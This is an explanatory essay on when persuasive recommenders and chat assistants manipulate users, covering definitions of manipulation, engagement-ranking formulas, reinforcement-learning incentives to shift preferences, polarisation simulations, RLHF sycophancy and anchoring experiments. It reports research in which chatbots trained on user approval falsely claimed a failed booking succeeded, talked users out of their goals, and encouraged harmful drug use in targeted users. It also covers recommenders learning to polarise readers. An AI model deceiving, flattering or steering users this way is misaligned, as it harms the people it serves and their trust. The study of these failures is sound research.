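# Manipulation by Persuasive Recommender Systems and the Loss of User Trust

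## What is a persuasive recommender, and when does its influence count as manipulation?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News as examples. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products. A chat assistant that answers "which phone should I buy?" does much the same job when it chooses a few things to mention in its reply.

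People have limited attention, so what they see first has some effect on what they read, buy and believe. Steering is any influence by which a system moves users toward an outcome that its design favours, whether or not the influence is wrongful. A persuasive system is one that somebody built or instructed to change what its users believe, prefer or do. Manipulation is the kind of steering people object to, and philosophers still disagree about where it begins. The disagreement matters in practice because whether a feed counts as manipulative can depend on the definition used.

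### How a recommender picks

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the usual steps by which a large platform chooses what to show a user. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a quick, rough selection; on YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A ranking model scores each remaining item for this user at this moment. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that one creator does not fill the top of the screen.

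Most of the steering happens in the score. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reprints a simplified formula for a social media feed from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, dwell time is how long the user will probably stay on it, and the platform chooses the weights. To use invented numbers, suppose a calm repair video has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, and holds the user for 0.5 minutes. It scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.0 = 2.36. An angry rant has a 10% chance of a like, 15% of a comment and 8% of a share, and holds the user for 0.6 minutes. The platform's classifier gives it a 5% chance of being clickbait, so it scores 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.80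 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 3.25. The rant ranks higher even though the user is half as likely to like it and no rule explicitly favours rants.

The predictions come from the past behaviour of the user and of similar users. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) separates explicit signals, such as ratings, likes and searches, from implicit ones, such as viewing time, clicks and what the user ignores. The user's responses to each set of recommendations also become data for later ones.

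Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Brown gives the example of a user who skips one video and then stops on another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more, or may have hated the video and watched anyway. The user's spouse may have started talking. Or the video may just have been eye-catching, in which case the user might have no preference between the two, might prefer the first and think the second a waste of time, or might think both a waste of time and want something else. Because the log shows twelve seconds in every case, a feed that learns from behaviour alone has no good way to learn a user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to want less junk food.

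A chat assistant writes replies instead of sorting a list, and its nearest equivalent to the click is approval. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect people's judgements of replies, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and train the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. As in a recommender, the model predicts how a person will respond.

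### Side effects, paid promotion and systems built to persuade

Someone reads a news app every morning, and after a month she knows a lot about a strike she had never heard of before. The app ranked stories by how likely she was to open them. Changing her beliefs was a side effect, and probably a good one.

Someone searches for running shoes and sees, above the ordinary results, a shop that paid to be there. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe how this "sponsored search" was soon followed by advertising aimed at individuals, using data gathered across many websites. Here a third party has bought influence to make a sale. The system still predicts how users will respond, but partly on the advertiser's behalf.

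The meditation app Headspace is different again because its purpose is to change its users. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses it as an example of a technology designed to change behaviour, or to support people in changing it, in this case towards a more mindful way of living. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It has to change their beliefs about maths to be useful.

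Knowing that a system aims to persuade is not enough to tell whether it manipulates. Headspace and the maths tutor both aim to persuade, but they are also the ones whose users asked for the change. The news app has no persuasive purpose, yet it could still leave its reader with a badly distorted picture of the strike.

### Hidden influence

Some of the confusion comes from the word "persuasion", which in the broad sense covers every way of changing a mind, including pointing a gun at someone. Susser and colleagues use it only for rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can evaluate. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out later, so late shifts bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion because they are open and leave the decision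 with the staff. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them, because she leaves them no acceptable alternative, but they still understand what is going on and why they are giving in.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation influences a person's decision without their awareness. They illustrate this with two stories about a martini lover. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of him although he ought not to drink, and he gives in. Their influence is bad, but it is open, and he makes the choice himself. In the second, friends who know he worries about his weight quietly post articles on the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues count only the second as manipulation, even though it left him better off by his own standards, because he acted on someone else's plan without knowing there was one.

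Several refinements matter for recommenders. Someone must intend the influence to be hidden; accidents do not count. False beliefs are not required, since a true fact placed at the right moment can do the work. Exploiting a weakness, such as a bias or a low mood, is the usual means, and targeting the weakness of a particular person makes things worse, but hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition. (In a companion article, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, write the targeting and exploiting of vulnerabilities into the definition of online manipulation itself, so the two versions do not quite match.)

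Their clearest real case comes from advertising on Facebook. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked company strategy document about how to identify moments when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure", and how advertisers could use those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tools were used to target ads. As the newspaper described it, the practice would be hidden, exploit a weakness and single out individuals.

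The legal scholar Cass Sunstein questioned how much someone must reveal before their influence stops being hidden, asking whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions. Anyone can guess roughly why the picture of a diseased lung is there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put it there so that smokers would drink instead, the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense. This test is useful for recommenders but hard to apply, because it is unclear which assumptions people make about a feed. Many know that it is personalised, but far fewer could say what it scores.

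### Influence in plain sight

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are the standard problem cases for the hidden-influence view. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that people commonly call these manipulation even though they are hard to miss while they are happening. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognizes a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist but does not, in which case the person is acting on bad reasons.

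Klenk applies the objection to a ranked feed. Marianne, a moderate Republican, uses Twitter a lot. She believes that its algorithm favours emotional posts, and she knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the media and the Left. The reply about guilt trips doesn't fit her case well. Nothing forces her to open the app, so coercion seems the wrong word, and she hasn't considered a bad reason for resentment and accepted it.

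Klenk also has a more theoretical objection. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's vanity and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, the salesman has not manipulated this buyer, although he did exactly what he would have done to anyone else. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection. They hold that manipulation, like deceiving, has to succeed, but for practical purposes they focus on "manipulative practices", the strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's appeal to vanity would count as such a practice even if it failed.

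Klenk's own account defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if they use some method to try to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but later switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. The account easily covers Marianne's case. It also covers parents who coax small children, and officials who arrange a form so that people tick the healthier box. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulative" in a sense that does not by itself mean "wrong".

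The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly groups the remaining definitions by how they say manipulation works. Some say it bypasses reason, which is too broad if it includes every non-rational influence, such as dressing up for a job interview. Others say it tricks someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, which does not easily cover nagging. A third group defines it as a form of pressure, which covers nagging but was never meant to cover tricks. In 2025, the philosopher Robert Noggle tried to combine the trickery and pressure accounts by treating both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing a mistake. The same year, Shlomo Cohen argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever fit manipulation, and that cases only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

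A workable definition of manipulation by recommenders has to cover both the teenager who does not know why an ad appeared and Marianne, who does. One such definition is steering that is hidden from the user or that bypasses the user's judgement. "Bypasses" is vague, so some cases will stay in dispute.

### A video feed that gets angrier

Carroll and colleagues ask what it could mean for a system to manipulate people when no designer intended it to. They find four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose a viewer opens a video app for football highlights. In January his feed is mostly goals. By April it is mostly fans shouting about referees and club owners, and he watches for longer and is angrier about football.

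A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. With weights like those in the formula above, ranking angry clips higher clearly increases that reward. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that this explains part of the spread of angry content and clickbait on social media, along with the ordinary dynamics of networks and of supply and demand. They note that platforms have had to demote such content deliberately. But an incentive to show angry content to people who respond to it is more limited than an incentive to make people angrier so that they respond more later. The second exists only if the system's choices can change viewers in a way that increases later reward. An incentive alone also proves little, since a system may never learn to act on it.

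Intent is meant to separate a steady pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this doesn't imply the system has a mind or excuse its designers. One of the tests they collect, by co-author Ashton, borrows from criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action brings the result about, and benefit from it. The football feed had other clips available, and it benefits from the result. It can also observe something close to the result, since longer viewing shows up in its data. Foresight is doubtful, because a ranker that predicts only the next view does not foresee effects months later. One trained to maximise viewing over several months might meet the condition, though outsiders would struggle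 to show this without seeing inside the model.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The viewer knows that an algorithm picks his videos, but not that comments count three times as much as likes or that his feed has drifted. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same gaps in awareness matter in every context. They say that a person who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while one who is aware and does not assent is being coerced. That rule would class Marianne as coerced, which again seems wrong because she can close the app.

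Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition to a recommender requires choosing an alternative for comparison, such as a feed in order of posting, a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no app at all. During a bad season, the football fan might have become angry under any of these. His anger may also be justified, if the club's owners really are stripping its assets.

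Whether the feed is manipulative therefore depends on the definition. If manipulation requires all four elements, the feed probably doesn't qualify, because intent can't be demonstrated. For Susser and colleagues, the main issue is whether anybody at the company meant the influence to be hidden, and it doesn't matter whether the viewer is worse off. Klenk's definition is easier to meet. Whatever the result, a company acts manipulatively if it aims to keep the viewer watching and is indifferent to whether its method shows him any reason to. Klenk sets aside whether the algorithm itself can be a manipulator. The four elements are useful even to people who disagree about the definition. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing a system's incentives could stop it from learning the behaviour, and that making its operation less covert helps users decide whether to use it.

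### Why "any change in preference" is too broad

A preference shift is a change in what a user likes or wants that results from what the system showed. Zhu and colleagues equate manipulation with "any significant change in preference", but Carroll and colleagues reject that test. People change without anyone manipulating them, so comparing users before and after would count ordinary changes as manipulation. Many changes are improvements, as with the reader who now understands the strike. Users can also ask for a change. If a user asked a recommender to get them interested in mathematics and it succeeded, the test would count that as manipulation.

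The test also misses some manipulation. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation can succeed even when the person does what they would have done anyway. If a feed covertly manipulated someone into staying loyal to a brand they were never going to leave, there would be no shift to measure.

A better baseline is the change that would have happened without the recommender, which researchers call the natural shift. This accounts for how people ordinarily change as they grow and age, but it still requires value judgements. Somebody has to decide what "without the recommender" means, and whether a system should preserve a natural drift toward, for example, more extreme politics.

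### Suspecting manipulation and undergoing it

In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that its recommendations seemed deliberately tailored to their race, because the recommended films often had several Black characters. Brown describes the pattern as real but the targeting as unintended, because the system used whatever predicted engagement and had picked up something close to race. The users were right about the pattern but inferred a purpose that nobody had. This is perceived manipulation, which can occur without actual manipulation.

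People may also be manipulated and never complain, because they don't notice it. A teenager who sees an advertisement at a low moment cannot tell that the timing was deliberate. On the hidden-influence view, manipulation by definition fails if the target notices it in time. Susser and colleagues describe feeling manipulated as not fully understanding why you acted as you did, or whether your actions served your own ends or someone else's. People usually get that feeling afterwards, if at all. On Klenk's view, a person can notice the manipulation while it is happening and still be manipulated, as Marianne is.

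Users form folk theories, their own informal explanations of how an algorithm works and whom it serves. Brown gives the hypothetical example of Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed shows her content for conservative Muslim women because of her neighbourhood. Farah thinks the feed reflects her behaviour, so she concludes that she must be acting like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives.

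Surveys can therefore show that users suspect manipulation, but cannot establish that it occurred. Carroll and colleagues warn that users may be mistaken about how a system works, that its designers may not fully understand it either, and that merely asking people whether a system changed their behaviour nudges them toward saying yes. Suspicion is still worth studying in its own right, because what people infer about an attempt to persuade them (their persuasion knowledge) and their urge to resist it (reactance) depend on what they perceive, whether or not they are right.

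### Trust and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper on trust in workplaces, gives the most useful definition for this purpose: trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. You are more willing when you see ability, benevolence and integrity in the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles you find acceptable, so a firm whose only principle is profit lacks integrity in this sense unless you accept that principle.

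Mayer and colleagues say that ability, benevolence and integrity are grounds of trust and "not trust per se", and that each can vary without the others, which makes their model useful for thinking about steering. A customer may think a shop's product recommender is very good at finding things they like, but doubt its benevolence because they suspect it favours products with the highest profit margins. If the shop promised that payments never affect the order of its list, and they do, the customer also has reason to doubt its integrity. More accurate predictions would not resolve either doubt. Predictability, which is easy to mistake for trust, would not resolve them either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction but do not trust him with the news.

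The model needs some adjustment to fit software because it concerns two identifiable parties, and the trusted one must appear to act with a will of its own. A chat assistant that converses in the first person fits this description fairly naturally, but users of a feed may be judging the company instead of the feed itself.

Reliance is behavior, such as opening the feed, buying the suggested product or following the chatbot's advice. It often accompanies trust but does not require it. Mayer and colleagues make this point about coworkers, who may cooperate smoothly because a manager would punish any betrayal or because they have no alternative. Similarly, a seller who thinks a marketplace's ranking is rigged will keep listing there if that is where the buyers are. People can also trust without relying, as when someone is willing to trust a chat assistant's mortgage advice but never asks for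 it because they aren't buying a house.

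## Why would a recommender learn to change its users?

Suppose a company scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the recommender can raise this score by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. The designers probably had only better predictions in mind.

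The same goes for a system rewarded for engagement, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest two reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). There may be more content for some preferences, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild interests. A video app with a million angry football clips and two hundred on beekeeping can more easily keep a football fan watching than a beekeeper. If today's clips affect what a viewer likes next month, the app can gain more viewing time by turning beekeepers into football fans than by looking for more beekeeping clips, even if nobody at the company intends this.

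### The next click and the next ten rounds

Whether a recommender learns to change its users depends largely on how far ahead it counts rewards. A next-click system, which researchers call "myopic", shows whatever has the best chance of a click right now. Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward over time. In a recommender, the action is showing an item, the reward is usually a click or something like it, and the program chooses based on a "state", typically a record of how the user responded to recent items. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the current click counts, while close to 1, a click many rounds away counts nearly as much as one now.

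In this example with invented numbers, a feed can show a viewer moderate or provocative items. Moderate items earn 0.5 clicks a round. Provocative items earn 0.3 clicks a round for the first four rounds, while the viewer doesn't much like them, and 0.8 a round once the viewer's taste has shifted. Over ten rounds, moderate items earn 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks and provocative items earn 4 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.0. Provocative items are behind by 2.8 to 3.0 after six rounds but lead by 3.6 to 3.5 after seven. A system will therefore shift the viewer's taste if it plans at least seven rounds ahead, but not if it plans six.

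Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the plan. Over the same ten rounds, a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the provocative items ahead, 3.49 to 3.26, while a factor of 0.8 puts the moderate items ahead, 2.23 to 2.09.

A next-click system has no incentive to cause the shift, because in every round before it happens, a provocative item has a 0.3 chance of a click and the alternative has a 0.5 chance. But if something else, such as links from a friend, gets the viewer past the fourth provocative item, the system will switch to provocative items at once and keep showing them. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, next-click recommenders also pushed users' preferences towards a single spot, though less strongly than recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

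The planning system can learn its strategy without a concept of taste if its data contains enough long sequences in which viewers who were shown provocative items early clicked more later.

### Political articles for simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour "user tampering" and explain what makes it possible. A log of clicks doesn't show why people clicked, as with Brown's viewer who stopped on a video for twelve seconds. But recommendations can change a user's interests, which affect later clicks and therefore the system's later reward.

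Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if a system can increase its expected reward by tampering. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in some situations, its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation, but can hardly do so on a live platform.

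In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a reader 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. It trains on five readers. The most left-wing one starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing reader tends to raise that reader's chance of clicking left-wing articles, up to a ceiling of 75%, and left-wing articles have the opposite effect on right-wing readers, making them more likely to click right-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule, in simplified form, from research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and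 set the discount factor to 0.999, so the thirtieth click counted for about 97% as much as the first.

The trained recommender showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed what kind of readers they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing readers got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The polarising rule didn't apply to the centrist reader, which makes him a useful control. The recommender could not change him, and it mostly showed him centrist articles throughout. The three phases also appeared with four kinds of readers that were not included in training.

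Tampering improved the recommender's performance only slightly. A crude comparison recommender, which showed random articles for the first ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, performed about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a fairly harmless one did almost as well. The result also suggests that ruling out tampering would have reduced performance very little, at least in this small simulation.

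In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) studied what happens when the designer does want to change people. Each simulated reader has a belief score from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Readers drift towards articles close to their own view, move away from distant ones, and may leave the platform if they see too many articles they don't want to click. Sparr trained one recommender on all clicks, one only on clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and one only on clicks on articles near the centre. He tested these three and two untrained recommenders on the same 1,000 readers.

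| Recommender | What it earned points for | Click rate | Readers who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No training | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule: sample for 25 rounds, then repeat the most-clicked category | No training | 61% | 20% |
| Plain | Any click | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | Far-left and far-right clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | Lean-left, centre and lean-right clicks | 51% | 23% |

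The polarising recommender moved most readers to around −0.8 or 0.8. It typically gave moderate partisans mild articles from their own side first, and more extreme ones once they were engaged. Readers in the centre were the hardest to move, and nearly half of them quit.

The plain recommender had the same kind of goal as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but it did not drive its readers to the extremes. It gathered them around −0.5 and 0.25, near where the population had already clustered. The incentive to shift people therefore depends a good deal on how they change. It probably also matters that Sparr's readers could leave, so the recommender risked losing them if it showed them a run of unwelcome articles.

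Sparr considers the lower click rates and higher reader losses a strong argument against deploying manipulative recommenders. That seems right for the depolarising recommender. But the polarising one's click rate was only one percentage point lower than the plain recommender's, and it lost only three more readers in every hundred, which an owner with a political purpose might accept.

### Short-sighted systems in a competition

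Krueger and colleagues show that a recommender can learn to change its users even when it is trained to be short-sighted, counting only the next click. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the system behaves as if it did not, and "revealed" if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. Short-sighted training is meant to keep the incentive to change users hidden, since such a system gains nothing by changing anyone.

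One experiment put short-sighted learners into population-based training. In this common technique, engineers train many copies of a system at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learns only from its immediate reward, but a copy that happens to have made its own situation easier scores well at the next comparison and gets duplicated.

Their simplest test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. An agent that values only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did. Agents from large populations with regular selection often cooperated, even though they all had a discount factor of 0.

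Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. With 20 copies of the recommender and a selection step every ten rounds, predictions became accurate sooner than without selection. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster, typically until only one type was left. Accuracy can improve either because unpredictable users leave or because their interests change. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a recommender seems to need to learn fairly well before it can improve accuracy by changing its users.

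Companies run competitions of this kind too, usually as A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the chatbots mainly on trained annotators' judgements of individual replies. It also used predictions of whether a user would write back within ten minutes to help choose training examples. It then compared each new version with its predecessor in a seven-day test. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, and the best raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%.

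None of this shows that the chatbots changed what anyone likes, and selecting among eight versions is much weaker than the selection Krueger and colleagues used. But a version that made people want more of a chatbot's company would pass a week-long engagement test just as easily as one with better conversation. Expressing romantic interest may be one such behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which included some very heavy chatbot users, found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This correlation may not be causal, since people who are enjoying a long conversation may also be more likely to flirt.

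### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chat assistant trained on people's approval can win it more directly by agreeing with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes assistants more sycophantic. In the standard setup, ideal training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours high reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

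Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a user states something false, the untrained model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. People rate agreement slightly higher, so agreeing replies get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0. After training with β = 1, the model agrees 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or 54%, of the time. With β = 2, this rises to 76%. If the untrained model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise this to just under 3%, so a model that already gives a high probability to correcting the user is fairly safe.

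When optimization is weak, whether a model learns to agree with its users depends on whether agreeing replies get a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to the people who rate the replies. If raters favour replies that affirm their views, the reward model learns to favour them too. Such differences were common in the paper's experiments.

This has happened in a deployed product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, along with other changes. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI launched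 it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled trial, in which Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

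A system has an incentive to change its users, rather than just flatter them, when its rating depends on what they go on to want or do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, played by other language models. In one task, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. Admitting the error tends to bring a bad rating. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. When the researchers filtered the training data to remove conversations that a second model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying and instead got a better rating by trying to talk users out of wanting the trip it couldn't book.

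Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users rated the chatbot well for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice.

### Would real users and real systems behave like this?

The simulated users all change because a programmer wrote a rule or prompt that makes them do so. Krueger and colleagues say that users shift in their news environment "by construction", and Sparr had to guess click probabilities because real data was lacking. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that simulations' assumptions may limit how well their results apply to real platforms. People can also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users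 vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own tastes. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions.

The simulations support the claim that if recommendations can shift tastes in a direction that improves the recommender's performance, and reward or selection covers enough time, a recommender trained by ordinary methods can learn to shift them on its own. Programming simulated users to be changeable is a fair way to test this. Krueger and colleagues kept their users' changeability fixed and varied only the learning method, so the extra shift came from the method. The simulations cannot establish that real people change enough for the strategy to work, which has to be measured on real people. But the 2% result from Williams and colleagues means that the average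 user need not be very changeable.

There is also some field evidence that live recommenders learn from changes in behaviour that were not intended as training. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from how users responded to the campaign, and the platform stayed more engaging after it ended. This shows that the system adapted, but not that it planned to change anyone.

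The other doubt is whether deployed systems plan far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the companies behind notable work on reinforcement learning for recommenders, and say this work has brought significant gains in real use. But a system can use reinforcement learning and still optimize only for the next few minutes, and it is hard to tell from public sources how many rounds ahead any live feed plans.

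More is known about chatbots, and the evidence suggests that they optimise over short horizons. The Meta AI version that Han and colleagues trained most heavily to earn heart reactions began saying goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. A system optimising for use a week later would be unlikely to push people to end conversations. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to model. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training.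 They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

Developers have reasons to want longer horizons. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, says that short-term preference signals lead to replies that feel supportive in the moment but work against people's longer-term interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" after the failed update, and Han and colleagues list retention among their future targets. A longer horizon should help against flattery that pleases users at first but disappoints them later. It would also give the system a reason to change users slowly, which a short horizon does not. In the ten-round example, the provocative items bring a gain only from the seventh round.

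## How far do recommendations change what people like and believe?

To find out whether recommendations change real people, researchers have to alter what a recommender shows to a randomly chosen group, later ask both that group and everyone else what they like and believe, and compare the answers. The comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway.

### The pull of a predicted rating

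Many shops and streaming services show customers a prediction of how much they will like something, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether this prediction affects how much people say they liked the item afterwards. They published the full work in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*.

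In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Before watching, some read that a recommender predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read that it predicted 1.5. Both predictions were made up. The average rating was 3.48 in the high group, 2.78 in the low group and 3.22 among people who saw no prediction. The high and low groups differed by 0.71 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out the ratings are). Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.8 SD large.

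This is an example of anchoring. People making a judgement often start from a value they have just seen and tend to adjust it too little. In a classic demonstration, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people how many African countries were in the United Nations. The guesses leaned towards the number on the wheel, although everyone could see that it was random.

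Some people saw the predicted rating only after the episode had finished, and its pull was not significantly weaker (averages of 3.43 against 2.88). Others saw it beforehand but read that the recommender was in an early stage of development. Their averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a gap that could easily be chance. With about thirty people in each group, this result can't rule out a small pull, but it suggests that people treat the predicted rating partly as advice and discount it if the recommender seems poor.

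The second experiment used real predictions. A recommender learned the tastes of 197 people, chose a show that each of them had not seen, and predicted their rating. The researchers then displayed the prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 points, lowered it by 1.5 points, or displayed nothing. Because people watched different shows, the researchers compared their rating drift:

Rating drift = the user's rating − the system's true prediction

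Drift is the viewer's rating minus the true prediction, which is the system's prediction before any alteration. If the system predicts 3.0 but displays 4.5, and the viewer then gives the show 3.5, the drift is +0.5. Average drift was 0.40 after a raised prediction and −0.12 after a lowered one, a gap of 0.53 SD. It was 0.13 among people who saw the unaltered prediction and 0.14 among people who saw none, so showing an unaltered prediction had no measurable effect.

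In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 points. Ratings drifted by an average of 0.35 points for every point of alteration, and the relationship was nearly linear. The correlation between alteration and drift averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 for one person to 0.87 for another.

These results may not show a shift in preferences. Faulty memory is not a good explanation for them, because people had only just watched the show or read the joke, whereas earlier experiments with the film recommender MovieLens asked people to re-rate films from memory. But people saw the prediction only after watching the episode, so it cannot have made the episode funnier. The simplest reading is that the prediction changed people's answers more than their enjoyment. It would be better evidence of a change in taste if people went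 on to choose more of what they had overrated, but none of the three experiments tested this. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) suggests some effect beyond ratings, citing earlier research in which recommendations also influenced economic behaviour.

A change in people's answers still affects the recommender, because it uses those answers as data. Suppose it predicts 4 for a viewer who would have given a show 3. If seeing the prediction raises the viewer's rating to 3.35, the system records an error of 0.65 instead of 1. It then looks more accurate than it is, and its record of the viewer's taste is wrong. In Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020), Bockstedt warns that such errors keep reproducing themselves, and that a company could use this effect to promote more expensive products.

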